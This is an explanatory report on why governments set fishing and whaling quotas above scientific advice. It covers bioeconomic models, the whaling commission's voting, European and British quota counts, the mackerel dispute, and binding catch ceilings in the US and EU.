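If the cost of catching an animal doubles whenever the stock halves, and profit falls to zero when the stock is down to a fifth of its unfished size, the most profitable stock of whales rises from zero to 29% of the unfished size, and that of cod rises from 35% to 51%. These figures use the same growth and discount rates as before. If hunting is cheaper, so that whalers and fishers break even at a twentieth of the unfished size, the most profitable stocks are only 9% for whales and 40% for cod.

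Grafton, Kompas and Hilborn (2007), in *Economics of overexploitation revisited*, studied four fisheries and found that the most profitable stock size was larger than the size that gives the maximum sustainable yield. One of these fisheries was for orange roughy, a long-lived and very slow-growing fish. Clark, Munro and Sumaila (2010), in *Limits to the Privatization of Fishery Resources*, replied that the fear that private owners would fish a stock to extinction was "regrettably, not baseless". Grafton's group answered in a comment on that paper that nobody should presume extinction, even for a stock that grows much more slowly than the discount rate.

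The dispute turns on how catches respond to fishing effort and to the size of the stock. Both sides can write the catch as

catch = q × effort^α × stock^β

where q is a constant. According to Munro and Sumaila, Clark proved that extinction can never be the most profitable course in this model if α and β add up to more than 1. If they add up to 1 or less, some combination of prices, costs and discount rates makes extinction pay. Grafton's group had estimated the two numbers for one of its own fisheries, and they added up to exactly 1. The general argument therefore settles little, and each stock needs its own measurements.

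The most profitable stock size for minke whales in the northeast Atlantic depends heavily on prices and costs. *Economics and the Resumption of Commercial Whaling* estimated that the stock would settle at about 82,000 adults without whaling. With high prices and efficient boats, the most profitable stock was between 51,000 and 59,000, or roughly 62 to 72% of that number. With less favourable prices and costs, whaling was not worth resuming.

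Costs protected the northern cod and the blue whale much less. Cod crowd together as their numbers fall, so trawlers can keep catching them cheaply, and β is low for such fish. Blue whales became expensive to look for, but crews hunting fin whales met them by chance and could kill them at little extra cost. Fin whales fit the cost model better. By the mid-1960s the Norwegian ships could not find enough of them to fill their quota. The price of whale oil then fell from £85 a ton to £49 in 1968, which helped drive Norway out of the Antarctic while some fin whales were still alive.

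The initial size of the stock can also matter. Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource*, dropped the assumption that benefits rise in proportion to the catch. They found that extinction could still be the best course for an owner with a high discount rate, but only if the stock was already small. Such an owner might therefore sensibly keep a healthy stock but wipe out a depleted one.

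### Ships that are already paid for

Clark's first model also assumes that an owner can sell unwanted ships for what they cost, but a factory ship has few other uses. In *The Optimal Exploitation of Renewable Resource Stocks*, Clark, Clarke and Munro (1979) modelled a sole owner whose boats cannot be resold. Before buying the boats, the owner counts their price as a cost of fishing. Afterwards that money cannot be recovered, so only running costs such as fuel and wages matter. Fishing therefore remains worthwhile at a lower stock than would have justified buying the boats.

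In the whale example above, the most profitable stock was 29% of the unhunted level when whalers broke even at 20%. If the ships account for half of all costs, the most profitable stock drops to 16% once the company has bought them. The company then hunts with its whole fleet until the stock reaches that level, and can let the whales recover towards 29% as the ships wear out. Munro and Sumaila note that this adjustment could take several decades for slow-growing stocks, as Clark and Lamberson showed for whaling.

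This helps explain why companies with too many ships wanted high catch limits even when they could see the whales disappearing. They need not have been short-sighted, since the mistake, if any, was building so many ships. Clark and Lamberson (1982), in *An economic history and analysis of pelagic whaling*, trace the overexpansion to the arrival of seagoing factory ships in 1926.

### The ratchet

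A single owner would at least plan the size of the fleet. *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, 1993) describes how fleets grow when nobody does. A run of good years encourages companies to buy boats and build processing plants. When catches return to normal or fall below it, the industry asks the government for help, which is hard to refuse because jobs are at stake. The government pays a supposedly temporary subsidy, which keeps too many boats fishing. Because nothing restrains investment in good years and strong pressure prevents cuts in bad ones, each cycle leaves a larger fleet. The idea of this "ratchet" came from earlier work by John Caddy and John Gulland, who had served with Holt on the whaling commission's outside committee.

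Whaling went through the first half of the cycle twice. Between 1927/28 and 1930/31, the number of factory ships in the Antarctic rose from 17 to 41, and whale oil production rose from nearly one million barrels to 3.6 million. The price collapsed, and Norwegian companies, which had borrowed heavily to buy their ships, kept their whole fleet at home the next season. After the Second World War, oil prices were high until about 1951, and the number of catcher boats doubled.

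The second half of the cycle fits less well. After the first slump, companies gave each ship a quota that owners could trade, so that the owners of newer ships could buy out the older ones. In the early 1960s governments helped their whalers mainly by defending high catch limits, which worked like a subsidy but depleted the whales. But the fleet did shrink, from 21 factory ships in 1961/62 to ten by the time the limit reached 4,500 units. Japan bought several of the others for their quotas and commonly scrapped the vessels. The ratchet can explain a delay of several years in whaling, but not a fleet that stayed too large indefinitely.

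Newfoundland fits the ratchet more closely, because it had a building boom while the cod stock grew, then high quotas and a large aid programme after the scientists cut their advice. Grafton (2014) blames the collapse on overfishing by "too many vessels, chasing too few fish". However, forecasts did as much harm as large catches, because companies built for a quota that never came. The emergency payments after the closure also differed from the ratchet's subsidies, because they supported people while they were not fishing for cod.

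Many governments have tried to shrink fishing fleets by buying boats from their owners. Munro and Sumaila point out that owners who expect such an offer face less risk when they buy a boat, so the prospect of a buyout acts as a subsidy. This can encourage overinvestment before any owner is paid.

Ludwig and colleagues' claim that people "inevitably" overexploit natural resources goes further than the ratchet and is too strong, because their own article contains an exception. Managers of Pacific salmon had let more fish spawn over the previous 30 years and had reduced catches on the high seas, and Alaska was landing record numbers, partly because of favourable ocean conditions. In a published response, *Developing Ecological Research That Is Relevant for Achieving Sustainability*, Costanza (1993) agreed wholeheartedly with Ludwig and colleagues' advice to act before scientists reach a consensus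 and to distrust claims of sustainability.

Norway's spring-spawning herring are a better counterexample because the stock had already collapsed, in the early 1970s. Norway kept the fishery closed for 20 years, and Per Sandberg of Norway's fisheries directorate later used Clark and Munro's rule to judge that the closure had been a sound investment. The boats and crews could easily move to other work, according to Munro and Sumaila, while most of Newfoundland's plant workers could not. This mobility helps explain how Norway managed the closure.

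Hilborn, one of the three who described the ratchet, also became more hopeful. He co-wrote the 2007 study of four fisheries, which found that larger stocks would bring larger profits. That gives fishing companies a reason to accept lower catches, but, as he explained in the University of Washington's *Contrarian approach could mean more fish* (2007), only where fishers or groups of fishers hold a guaranteed share of the catch, not where anyone can catch more by buying a bigger boat.

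### Voting when the loser can object

At the whaling commission, a majority that wanted to stop the depletion also had to account for the objection procedure. In 1963, members who favoured a limit of 4,000 units voted for 10,000. Their choice makes sense as a game with two moves, in which the members vote and the whaling countries then decide whether to object. A member who expects an objection should compare the limits that would apply after it, rather than the numbers on the ballot.

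| Limit the commission adopts | Expected response | Limit that applies to the whaling fleets |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 units | At least three whaling countries object | 15,000 |
| 10,000 units | No objection | 10,000 |
| 12,000 units | No objection | 12,000 |

A member who wanted as little whaling as possible got the best result by voting for 10,000 units. Each whaling country had a lowest limit that it would accept without objecting, and since one objection usually set off others, the commission could go no lower than the highest of these limits. Whether the scientists estimated the sustainable yield at 1,000 units or 6,000, the result would still have been 10,000, unless their advice persuaded a whaling country to accept less.

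A country was less likely to accept a limit the more it could gain by objecting. A limit of 10,000 units would have reduced the fleets' catch by about 1,300 from the previous season, while a limit of 4,000 would have reduced it by more than 7,000. This also explains why the commission made so many of its cuts after the fleets had failed to fill the limit, when countries had little to gain by objecting.

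The fear of objections was reasonable. Japan held 46% of the total quota in 1963/64 and the Soviet Union 20%, and both filled their shares. Under a limit of 15,000, they could have taken 9,900 units together instead of 6,600. The compromise may have spared up to 3,300 units of whales, if the two fleets could have found that many.

Abolishing the right to object would have changed less than it seems, because governments could also leave, as Norway and the Netherlands did in 1959. Leaving took longer than objecting, and a country that left lost its vote. Without the objection procedure, the whaling countries might have accepted a limit somewhat below 10,000, but they could still have left rather than accept 4,000.

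The model poorly predicts the 1964 vote, when a failure to agree would leave the whalers with no limit. By the same reasoning as for 1963, the other members should have accepted the Japanese and Soviet proposal for 8,500 units, but they voted it down. According to the commission's annual report, which Holt quotes, non-whaling countries could not vote for a limit much higher than the scientific evidence justified. Their refusal did no obvious harm, because the whaling countries set themselves a voluntary limit, and a year later everyone agreed on 4,500 units. Because the model covers only a single vote, it leaves out what members may gain later by refusing a bad offer.

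It also has trouble explaining why Japan accepted that figure, which cut its catch by almost half. One possible reason is that Japan had bought so many ships and quotas that it held 52% of the total. A country that takes half the catch receives about half the benefit of any whales it leaves alive, so it has more reason to conserve them than a country with 6%. This is the logic of the commons again, and it conflicts with Holt's view that the talks only arranged an orderly end to whaling.

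Canada's cod quotas involved no such voting game, because the minister decided alone. An objection procedure can lead a body to ignore its scientists, but this can also happen without one.

### Production targets and jobs

All these models assume that people are trying to make money, or at least to catch as much as they can openly. Soviet whaling fleets worked to production targets in the state's economic plan. Holt reports that Soviet sales of sperm whale oil in Europe brought in tens of millions of dollars between 1960 and 1972, but a crew with a target to meet had no reason to compare the growth of a whale stock with an interest rate. The secret Soviet catches also undermine the voting model. A government that can break a limit without anyone noticing has no need to object to it, which may have made it easier for the Soviet Union to propose a limit of 4,000 units in 1965.

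Other governments had their own reasons for whaling. Germany began whaling in the Antarctic in the 1930s to become self-sufficient in fats, and made Unilever, a soap and margarine company, pay for factory ships with earnings it could not take out of Germany. After the war, the American occupation authorities helped Japan resume whaling because the country was short of protein. A government short of food could care more about next year's supply than about any return on investment.

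In Canada, ministers were protecting jobs. A smaller fleet often makes more money, so the most profitable catch can differ from the one that employs the most people. Quaas and Stöven (2013) modelled this conflict for northeast Arctic cod. In their model, the people who use the fish or supply the labour and capital prefer larger catches than the producers do. Tighter management leaves these groups worse off unless the stock is severely depleted and they care a good deal about the future. A minister could therefore favour a high quota for the sake of Newfoundland's plant workers rather than company profits.

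Closing a fishery also costs a government money. *On the Optimality of a Fishery Moratorium* used conditions in 1992 to compare the northern cod closure with continued fishing. In its main calculation, the closure was the worse option because payments to people out of work cost much more than the larger future catches would bring in. The result reverses if the cod grow fast enough, the price of cod is high enough or the discount rate is low enough. Counting relief payments as a full cost is also debatable, since they only transfer money from taxpayers to fishers, though a finance ministry would still count them.

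Clark's model is not rescued by assuming that ministers had a very high discount rate because they cared mostly about the next election, since some discount rate will fit almost any catch. The assumption also misdescribes the decision of 1989, because Siddon, the fisheries minister, was not trying to run the stock down. He set a limit that he expected to hold it steady at about a million tonnes, a sixth of Schijns and colleagues' estimate of the unfished stock. With a growth rate of 0.17 and no harvest costs, an owner would choose to hold the stock at that level if the discount rate were about 11%, which is high for a government but ordinary for a company.

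## How often quotas exceed scientific advice today

The whaling commission and the northern cod fishery are famous because they failed, so measuring how often governments exceed their scientists' advice requires counts across many stocks. The best counts cover European waters, where ICES recommends a maximum catch for most commercial stocks and ministers then agree the limits, usually in December. In these counts, a "quota" is the total limit for a species in one area of sea, not one country's share.

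### How researchers count

The basic method is to subtract the catch ICES advised from the limit ministers agreed. The result depends heavily on how the researcher adds up the differences, as three invented stocks show.

| Stock | Advice (tonnes) | Quota (tonnes) | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100,000 | 110,000 | 10% |
| B | 1,000 | 2,000 | 100% |
| C | 50,000 | 40,000 | None |

Two of the three quotas (67%) exceed the scientific advice. The average excess is 37% if every stock counts equally, but dividing the 11,000 excess tonnes by the total advice gives only 7%. Subtracting stock C's shortfall from the excess in the other two quotas reduces the figure to less than 1%.

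In *Landing the blame*, Carpenter, Kleinjans and colleagues (2016) weighted stocks by tonnage. They did not let quotas below scientific advice offset those above it, reasoning that leaving more of one species in the sea does not necessarily help another recover.

Quotas are also hard to compare with scientific advice because they often cover different areas. ICES gives advice for a biological stock, while politics or convenience often determined the boundaries of the quota areas. Carpenter and colleagues asked the European Commission how it matched the two and got no explanation. Where a stock covered several quota areas, the researchers divided the advice equally among them, which can make a quota appear to exceed the advice when it doesn't. Suppose ICES advises 10,000 tonnes for a stock, and ministers allow 7,000 in one area and 3,000 in another. The total matches the advice, but an equal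 split assigns 5,000 tonnes to each area, so the first quota looks 40% too high.

Discards also complicate the comparison between quotas and scientific advice. Since January 2019, European Union rules have required boats to land everything they catch, with exemptions for some boats. The European Commission deducts an allowance for these exemptions when it turns advice into a quota. Outside researchers learned the percentages deducted only because ClientEarth, a group of campaigning lawyers, obtained them through an information request.

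Anglers can push the total catch above scientific advice even when the commercial quota is below it. ICES advised that people should remove no more than 3,310 tonnes of pollack from the waters west and south of Britain in 2026. The British and EU negotiators left 993 tonnes of this for anglers and gave the rest to commercial boats, although anglers had recently been taking about 1,559 tonnes a year. The expected total catch was therefore 17% above the advice.

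Counts of how often quotas exceed scientific advice leave out many quotas. Carpenter and colleagues collected about 3,000 quota decisions but could compare only half of them with ICES advice.

### European quotas from 2001 to 2020

According to Carpenter and colleagues, EU ministers set quotas an average of 20% above scientific advice between 2001 and 2015, an excess of about 471,000 tonnes a year. The excess fell from 33% in 2001 to 7% in 2015, but about seven in ten quotas were above the advice throughout the period.

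Carpenter and Kleinjans worked for the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank that wants ministers to follow the advice. The foundation continued their work in *Landing the blame*, a series of briefings that ended in 2020. From 2001 to 2019, about six in ten quotas exceeded the advice. The average excess fell from 39% to 10%, and the share of quotas above the advice fell from eight in ten to five in ten. For 2020, the average excess in the northeast Atlantic was 4%.

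The foundation published its data, so anyone can check the calculations. The excess for 2001 is 33% in one of its series and 39% in the other, so the exact percentages depend on the method. Both series show a downward trend much larger than that difference.

Between 2001 and 2015, Denmark and Britain gained the most tonnes above scientific advice. Relative to their advised catch, Spain and Portugal gained the most, at 37% each, compared with 10% for Finland. John Gummer, a former British fisheries minister, said the arguments over quotas were "not about conservation, unless of course you are arguing about another country". Ministers negotiate in private, so the foundation uses these national figures as a guide to which governments are responsible.

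The amount by which a country's quotas exceed the advice is weak evidence of what its minister asked for, however. Sweden topped the foundation's table for 2020, with quotas 32.5% above the advice, almost entirely because of one herring quota that it shared with Denmark. The EU had agreed that quota with Norway, and ministers accepted it without change. Documents that ClientEarth obtained show that Sweden had supported the EU's 2020 deadline for sustainable fishing.

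Countries whose fleets faced larger recommended cuts generally received quotas further above the scientific advice, and the size of those cuts accounts for a little over half of the variation between countries in Carpenter and colleagues' data. They cite an earlier study by Biais, which found that between 1984 and 1992 ministers followed the advice well only when it required small changes. The whaling commission had similarly made most of its cuts when they cost the fleets little.

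### The British government's assessments

Since 2022 the British government has published a yearly assessment of the quotas it negotiates with the EU, Norway and other neighbours. Government scientists assess the same 79 quotas each time.

| Year | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quotas in line with the advice | 27 | 26 | 27 | 32 | 36 | 36 | 31 |

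*Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (Gilmour and Bell, 2026) found that 31 quotas for 2026 (39%) passed its sustainability test, 46 (58%) failed and two could not be scored. *Against the evidence the UK continues to overfish its own waters*, by the campaign group Blue Marine Foundation, reported this as quotas exceeding scientific recommendations in 58% of cases. That overstates the result. A quota above the advice fails the first stage of the test, but a quota that passes that stage can still fail the second, usually because the international catch exceeded the advice in at least two of the last three years with data.

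Gilmour and Bell list 18 quotas that failed only at the second stage, so at least 28 of the 79 quotas (35%) were above the advice. The government gave a lower number, telling the UK Parliament that it had gone above the headline advice for 18 stocks in its talks with the EU. Some of these limits only covered fish that boats catch by accident while pursuing other species. Setting such a limit at zero could close a healthy fishery.

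The fall from 36 passes to 31 also looks worse than it was. Seven quotas went from pass to fail, and two went the other way. Only one of the seven, for a flatfish called megrim, failed because negotiators agreed too high a limit. Three quotas for ling followed the advice but failed because of catches in 2022 to 2024. The other three, for sole and small-eyed ray, failed because new clauses let boats take part of their quota in a neighbouring area. The amounts were about five tonnes for the ray and about 36 tonnes for the sole.

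Quotas for poorly studied stocks were the least likely to follow scientific advice. Where ICES had enough data to estimate the maximum sustainable yield, 28 of 59 quotas were in line with its advice. Where it could give only more general precautionary advice, three of 20 were, down from seven of 21 in the UK government's *Assessing the sustainability of fisheries catch limits negotiated by the UK* (2024). Ministers may find it easier to reject advice backed by less evidence, though the assessments do not test this.

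### Froese's criticism of the advice

Comparing quotas with scientific advice does not reveal errors in the advice itself. In May 2025, Rainer Froese and five colleagues argued in *Science* that such errors were part of a "systemic failure". *Why Europe's Fisheries Management Needs a Rethink* (2025), published by Froese's own institute, GEOMAR in Kiel, summarizes their argument that ICES repeatedly predicted growth in stocks that were stagnant or shrinking, which Froese calls "phantom recoveries". They also argued that the European Commission then often proposed quotas higher than ICES had advised, and that ministers approved these or raised them further, so that in some years the quotas were larger than the stocks.

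Froese and colleagues' main example was the western Baltic, where cod and herring collapsed. Fishers often left part of the quota uncaught because the last fish cost more to find than they were worth. Froese and colleagues proposed an institution as independent as a central bank to set catch limits that ministers could not exceed.

ICES published its own response in *Science* that July. Three directors and scientists from Germany's federal fisheries institutes, which contribute to ICES's work, answered in more detail in *Has European fisheries management systematically failed?* (Zimmermann, Kraus and Kempf, 2025). They concede that the forecasts for the changing Baltic were too optimistic but deny that this was deliberate. They blame nutrient pollution, warming and a lack of oxygen, which made the past a poor guide to the future. They write that ICES has corrected for systematic errors since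 2020, and that from 2020 to 2023 ministers set quotas for western Baltic cod below the scientific advice.

The two sides therefore agree that some of the advice was too high but disagree about why. GEOMAR blames national demands for larger catches, which it thinks compromise every stage of the process, but offers little direct evidence that these demands changed the scientists' figures. Zimmermann and colleagues reply that forecasts for 63 stocks differed by an average of only 3% from the spawning stock observed a year later. However, the average could be this small even if the forecasts for a few depleted stocks were far off, and overestimates do the most harm to those stocks.

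GEOMAR reports that about 70% of the commercial stocks in northern EU waters are overfished, depleted or collapsed. Zimmermann and colleagues report that the share of European stocks fished too hard fell from just under 75% in 2004 to almost 20% in 2023. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the second covers only the present rate of fishing. A stock that is now lightly fished can remain depleted for many years, as the northern cod has.

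They also call the proposed institution undemocratic, because scientists shouldn't decide, for example, whether a depleted stock should recover slowly so that more fishing businesses survive. This is a good argument against letting scientists choose the goal, but not against binding ministers to a goal they have already chosen, as European law partly does.

### Mackerel and the sum of the shares

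Northeast Atlantic mackerel swim through the waters of several countries, which have not all agreed on how to divide the catch. One government may reasonably base its claim on its past catches, and another on how many of the fish are now in its waters. If the first claims 70% of the scientifically advised catch and the second claims 50%, their boats can take 120% of it without either country exceeding its own quota.

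Since 2010, mackerel catches have exceeded scientific advice by an average of 39%, according to the Icelandic Marine and Freshwater Research Institute's *Mackerel Scomber scombrus*. When Britain was leaving the EU, the New Economics Foundation warned that British politicians wanted a larger share of the shared stocks while the EU refused to accept a smaller one.

ICES (2024) advised a catch of a little over 576,000 tonnes for 2025, but ICES (2025) put the expected catch at 755,143 tonnes, about 31% more. By then scientists estimated that the spawning stock had fallen below its critical limit, the smallest size at which they expect it to produce young reasonably well. ICES applies a stricter rule below that limit, and it advised a catch of only 174,357 tonnes for 2026.

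In November 2025 the EU proposed adopting the advised catch limit for mackerel at the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission, which regulates fishing in international waters. Most members opposed it, according to the European Commission's *North-East Atlantic fisheries sway over serious disagreements on sustainable fishing* (2025). A month later Britain, Norway, Iceland and the Faroe Islands agreed on a limit of 299,010 tonnes, 72% above the advice. The EU complained that they had not consulted it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU angry over Atlantic mackerel fishing quotas set without it* (2025).

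The four governments also agreed on their shares, which appear in the record the Scottish Government published. Russia, which was not part of the deal, set its own quota of 67,548 tonnes, according to The Brussels Times' *EU-led restrictions slash Russian mackerel catch limits in tough new crackdown* (2026).

| Country | Share of the 299,010-tonne limit | Tonnes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
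| Britain | 30.55% | 91,300 | 91,300 |
| Norway | 26.40% | 78,900 | 170,300 |
| Faroe Islands | 12.00% | 35,900 | 206,200 |
| Iceland | 10.50% | 31,400 | 237,600 |
| Russia | About 22.5%, by its own decision | 67,500 | 305,100 |

Britain and Norway's shares together nearly equalled the advised catch. Russia's quota pushed the total above even the higher limit, without counting any EU catch. The trade magazine World Fishing reports that the EU based its provisional quota for the first half of the year on the scientific advice.

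The four governments presented their deal as progress. In the Scottish Government's *UK, Norway, Faroe Islands and Iceland reach mackerel arrangement* (2025), they count a reduction in fishing pressure of 9.23% of the limit, on top of an earlier 10.25%. World Fishing reported that they expected the coastal states together to take about 107.5% of the limit, compared with almost 118% without the deal. Under the deal, the coastal states would take about 321,000 tonnes, or 389,000 with Russia's quota added.

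In *Kvoteråd for pelagiske arter 2027* (2026), Norway's marine research institute, Havforskningsinstituttet, expected a catch of about 400,000 tonnes, some 226,000 tonnes above the advice. A little over half of the excess came from setting a limit above the advice, which was an override by any definition. The rest came from claims that added up to more than the limit.

Even so, the fleets were catching only about half as much as in 2025. The Norwegian institute's mackerel specialist, Are Salthaug, called this a severe cut. He said the cut and a fair number of young fish joining the spawning stock had kept the stock just above the critical limit in 2026. In August the regional commission also capped Russia's catch in international waters at 1,495 tonnes and barred other members' ships from refuelling boats that exceeded the cap. The measure does not cover fishing in national waters.

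The advised mackerel catch for 2027 is 352,938 tonnes, twice the previous figure. NewsIreland.EU's *Scientists advise cutting mackerel catch* (2026) also correctly described it as a cut of 11%, apparently measured from the expected catch in 2026. If the fleets caught 400,000 tonnes again in 2027, the excess over the advice would drop from 129% to 13% even though the catch hadn't changed. Salthaug warned that even if governments followed the new advice, the stock would have a 33% risk of falling below the critical limit in 2028.

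### Northern cod since the closure

Counting how often quotas exceed scientific advice can miss cases like Canada's management of northern cod since the closure. From 2006, DFO allowed a small inshore fishery despite the moratorium. The Narwhal (2021) reports that the fishery's quota rose from 4,000 tonnes in 2015 to 10,000 in 2016 and 13,000 in 2017, and stayed near that level even though DFO confirmed that the recovery had stalled. In a 2017 open letter, the biologists George Rose and Sherrylynn Rowe asked DFO to hold off on expanding the fishery.

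Hutchings argued that the larger quota went against the best scientific advice, citing a 2019 study in which Rose and Walters blamed overfishing for more of the cod's decline. But that study came out two years after the increase, and Rose and Walters were not DFO's advisers, so it does not prove an override. The quota was also small by 1980s standards. It was about 5% of Rose and Walters's low estimate of the 2017 stock, while the old F0.1 target allowed boats to take 18%. The critics objected to any increase while the stock was so depleted.

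The government rejected scientific advice more clearly when it decided not to list the cod as endangered under Canada's Species at Risk Act, which an independent scientific committee had repeatedly recommended. Hutchings, who had chaired the committee, said that a listing would have forced DFO to adopt protections such as a halt to all fishing. Comparisons of quotas with advised catches would not include that decision.

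The 2024 reopening of the commercial fishery is harder to judge because DFO had lowered its threshold for critical depletion a year earlier, and the spawning stock is still below the old threshold. A quota that follows advice based on the new threshold would count as compliant even if DFO was wrong to lower it.

### The size and direction of the excess

European fishing quotas often exceed scientific advice. About half did in the New Economics Foundation's count for 2020, and at least 35% did in the British assessment for 2026. These counts cover different sets of quotas, so the lower figure does not prove an improvement.

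When quotas exceed scientific advice today, the excess is usually much smaller than the 88% by which Canada exceeded its scientists' figure for cod in 1989. Mackerel is a large exception, and two other shared stocks have a similar problem. For blue whiting and Atlanto-Scandian herring, governments agree on a total but not on how to divide it, and then set quotas that add up to more. The Marine Stewardship Council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, calculated in *Mackerel supplies under threat as new scientific advice recommends 77% cut* that catches of these three stocks had exceeded the advice by more than 5.8 million tonnes in eight years. That is about 725,000 tonnes a year, more than the average yearly excess in all the EU quotas that Carpenter and colleagues studied.

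The average excess in EU quotas fell substantially between 2001 and 2020. The British assessments show further improvement until 2024 and a setback in 2026 that was partly technical. Ministers sometimes set limits below the advice. In October 2026 they raised the limit for central Baltic herring by 71% but kept it below ICES's recommendation, according to The Brussels Times' *EU raises crucial Baltic fishing quotas but keeps cod limits strict* (2026). They raised the sprat limit by 44%, in line with the advice. The advice was easy to follow in both cases because it allowed larger catches. The mackerel advice for 2026, by contrast, required a cut of more than three-quarters from the previous year's catch, and governments made a little over half of that cut.

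## What happened where advice was made binding

The governments that share the mackerel had no obligation to follow the scientific advice. Other governments have limited their own freedom to set catches above such advice. The United States made its scientists' figure a legal ceiling, the European Union set itself a deadline, and two tuna commissions set their limits by formula. Comparing a fishery before and after such a change is the closest available substitute for an experiment, although boats, prices and the number of young fish were changing at the same time.

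### The American ceiling

Eight regional councils plan most fishing in American federal waters. Their voting members include federal and state officials and people appointed from the fishing industry, and each council has a committee of scientists, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Councils could once set catch limits higher than their scientists advised, but Congress passed a law in 2006 forbidding this. The law borrowed heavily from the North Pacific council's practice, and the scientists' figures would bind the councils from the 2011 fishing year, according to the 2010 trade-magazine article *Avoiding Political Science*.

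The scientists begin with the overfishing limit, which is the catch they would expect from fishing at the rate that gives the maximum sustainable yield. Their estimate may be too high, so they subtract a margin. In one common method, the council decides what chance of overfishing it will accept, up to 50%, and the scientists judge how uncertain the estimate is:

ceiling = overfishing limit × e^(−z × σ)

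Here σ measures the uncertainty, and z depends on the accepted chance of overfishing. A 50% chance gives a z of 0, 40% gives 0.25 and 30% gives 0.52. The table shows the results for an overfishing limit of 10,000 tonnes.

| Accepted chance of overfishing | Ceiling for a well-studied stock (σ = 0.5) | Ceiling for a poorly studied stock (σ = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10,000 tonnes | 10,000 tonnes |
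| 40% | 8,810 tonnes | 7,760 tonnes |
| 30% | 7,690 tonnes | 5,920 tonnes |

The council may set its limit at or below the ceiling, so it still makes the political choice of how much risk to take, but it must do so before applying the formula. Greater uncertainty also lowers the permitted catch, as in the whaling formula that the commission never used.

The margin protects a stock from ordinary errors, but not from errors as large as Canada's. Taking 12% off CAFSAC's inflated figures for northern cod would hardly have helped. Similarly, scientists in New England thought in 2008 that Gulf of Maine cod were recovering well, but concluded in 2011 that the spawning stock was only about a fifth of the target size.

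### Less overfishing, but many depleted stocks

NOAA Fisheries, the US federal fisheries agency, counts two problems separately. In its *Fishery Stock Status Updates*, "overfishing" means that the catch rate is too high, and "overfished" means that the population is too small. The later figures below come from New Hampshire Public Radio's *U.S. Says Number of Overfished Fish Stocks at All-Time Low* (2018), National Fisherman's *NOAA's 2023 Status of Stocks highlights successful management* and Ocean Conservancy's *Drifting Off Course* (2026), a critical report by a campaign group.

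| Year | Stocks subject to overfishing | Overfished stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, before the ceilings applied | 41 | 45 |
| 2017 | 30 | 35 |
| 2023 | 21 | 47 |
| 2025 | Not given | 42 |

The number of stocks subject to overfishing fell by about half between 2007 and 2023, while the number of depleted stocks fell and then rose again. This is roughly what one would expect, because catch limits act directly on the catch. The number of depleted stocks also changes when scientists assess a stock for the first time, as they did for ten stocks in 2024, according to NOAA Fisheries' *Status of Stocks 2024*.

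That report also counts 51 stocks rebuilt since 2000, and Ocean Conservancy gives 52 by 2025. Some of them recovered before the ceilings took effect, so the 2006 law can't account for all of them. But Ocean Conservancy also cites an official analysis in which 65% of the stocks in rebuilding plans had flat or falling population estimates.

Several other changes could explain the drop in overfishing. According to the American Fisheries Society's *AFS Special Committee Report*, Congress had already defined and prohibited overfishing in 1996, and the annual limits of 2006 were an addition. The industry was also shrinking. Its inflation-adjusted revenue fell from $9.3 billion in 1988 to $5.3 billion in 2002, and in 2003 a federal buyout removed 91 trawlers from the West Coast. A smaller industry has less to lose from a strict limit and fewer people to lobby against it. The timing suggests that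 the binding limits continued an improvement begun by the earlier law and the industry's decline. They probably also made backsliding harder, since a council under pressure could no longer vote for a larger catch.

Limits can still fail after a council has set them. Ocean Conservancy reports that anglers routinely exceed their limits in some fisheries, because almost anyone may fish and managers can restrict only the season and the daily catch. In 2017, with no change to the scientists' ceiling, the Commerce Department lengthened the private anglers' federal season for red snapper in the Gulf of Mexico from three days to 42, while acknowledging that the anglers would exceed their limit.

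### The American system in 2026

The U.S. Department of Commerce (2025) told Congress in June 2025 that 90% of assessed stocks were not subject to overfishing and 88% were not overfished. Those figures are for the end of 2024, before large cuts to NOAA Fisheries, which produces the science. The agency has since lost nearly 550 of its roughly 3,000 employees, many of them career scientists, according to Ocean Conservancy. In April 2025, President Trump ordered the government to reduce regulatory burdens on fishing.

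NOAA usually publishes its legally required annual report on the stocks in spring, but it had not done so by late October 2025, according to Ocean Conservancy's *Recent Trends Impacting U.S. Fisheries and American Seafood* (2025). NOAA later published the report. Ocean Conservancy also complained that delayed decisions had in some cases allowed fishing above sustainable limits.

The legal ceiling remains, but setting it requires current data. The agency produced 183 assessments in 2025 for about 500 stocks, and its ships have lately spent only about half the necessary days at sea. Even before the cuts, according to Ocean Conservancy, survey vessels trawled the Gulf of Alaska only every other year, so scientists were slow to notice a decline in Pacific cod that ended in a collapse and a fishery closure.

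Poorer data should in principle mean a larger safety margin and smaller catches, which would give fishers a reason to defend the science budget. But a council that keeps using an old estimate may see no reason to change the limit until the fish are gone.

### Europe's 2020 deadline

In 2013 the European Union adopted a law requiring sustainable fishing rates by 2015 where possible and "at the latest by 2020 for all stocks". The law set ministers a goal but did not specify what would happen if they missed it. Unlike the American law, it did not forbid them to exceed a particular scientific figure.

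*EU Fisheries Management Still Not in Line With Scientific Advice*, a report by the Pew Charitable Trusts, compared 129 catch limits for 2020 with the scientific advice. Pew is an American foundation that campaigned for the EU's fisheries reform. The report found that 62 of the limits (48%) exceeded the advice, up from 42% for 2019. The European Commission, whose job was to propose lawful limits, had itself set 44% of its proposed limits above the advice.

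Of those 62 limits, 43 were for stocks with too little data for a full assessment. Andrew Clayton writes in The Pew Charitable Trusts' *In Setting 2021 Catch Limits European Fisheries Ministers Should Heed Science* that ministers increasingly accepted full scientific advice but took more risks when the evidence was thin. The American formula is more cautious when there is less evidence.

Catches did move closer to the advice, but the average excess had been falling since 2001, long before the reform. The law may have helped the trend continue. It has also not fully achieved its aims for fish stocks. ClientEarth's *Joint briefing series recommendations on fishing opportunities* quotes a finding by Froese and colleagues that only 28% of 50 stocks in the greater North Sea met the law's two aims in 2022 by being both large enough and sustainably fished. About 69% were too small, and 35% were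 still being overfished.

### What the European courts decided

An Irish environmental group challenged four of the catch limits for 2020. ICES had advised against any catch from two cod stocks, one whiting stock and one plaice stock, but ministers allowed boats to land some fish caught by accident. The legal adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union concluded in *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-330/22* (2023) that these limits were invalid because the law required sustainable limits from 2020.

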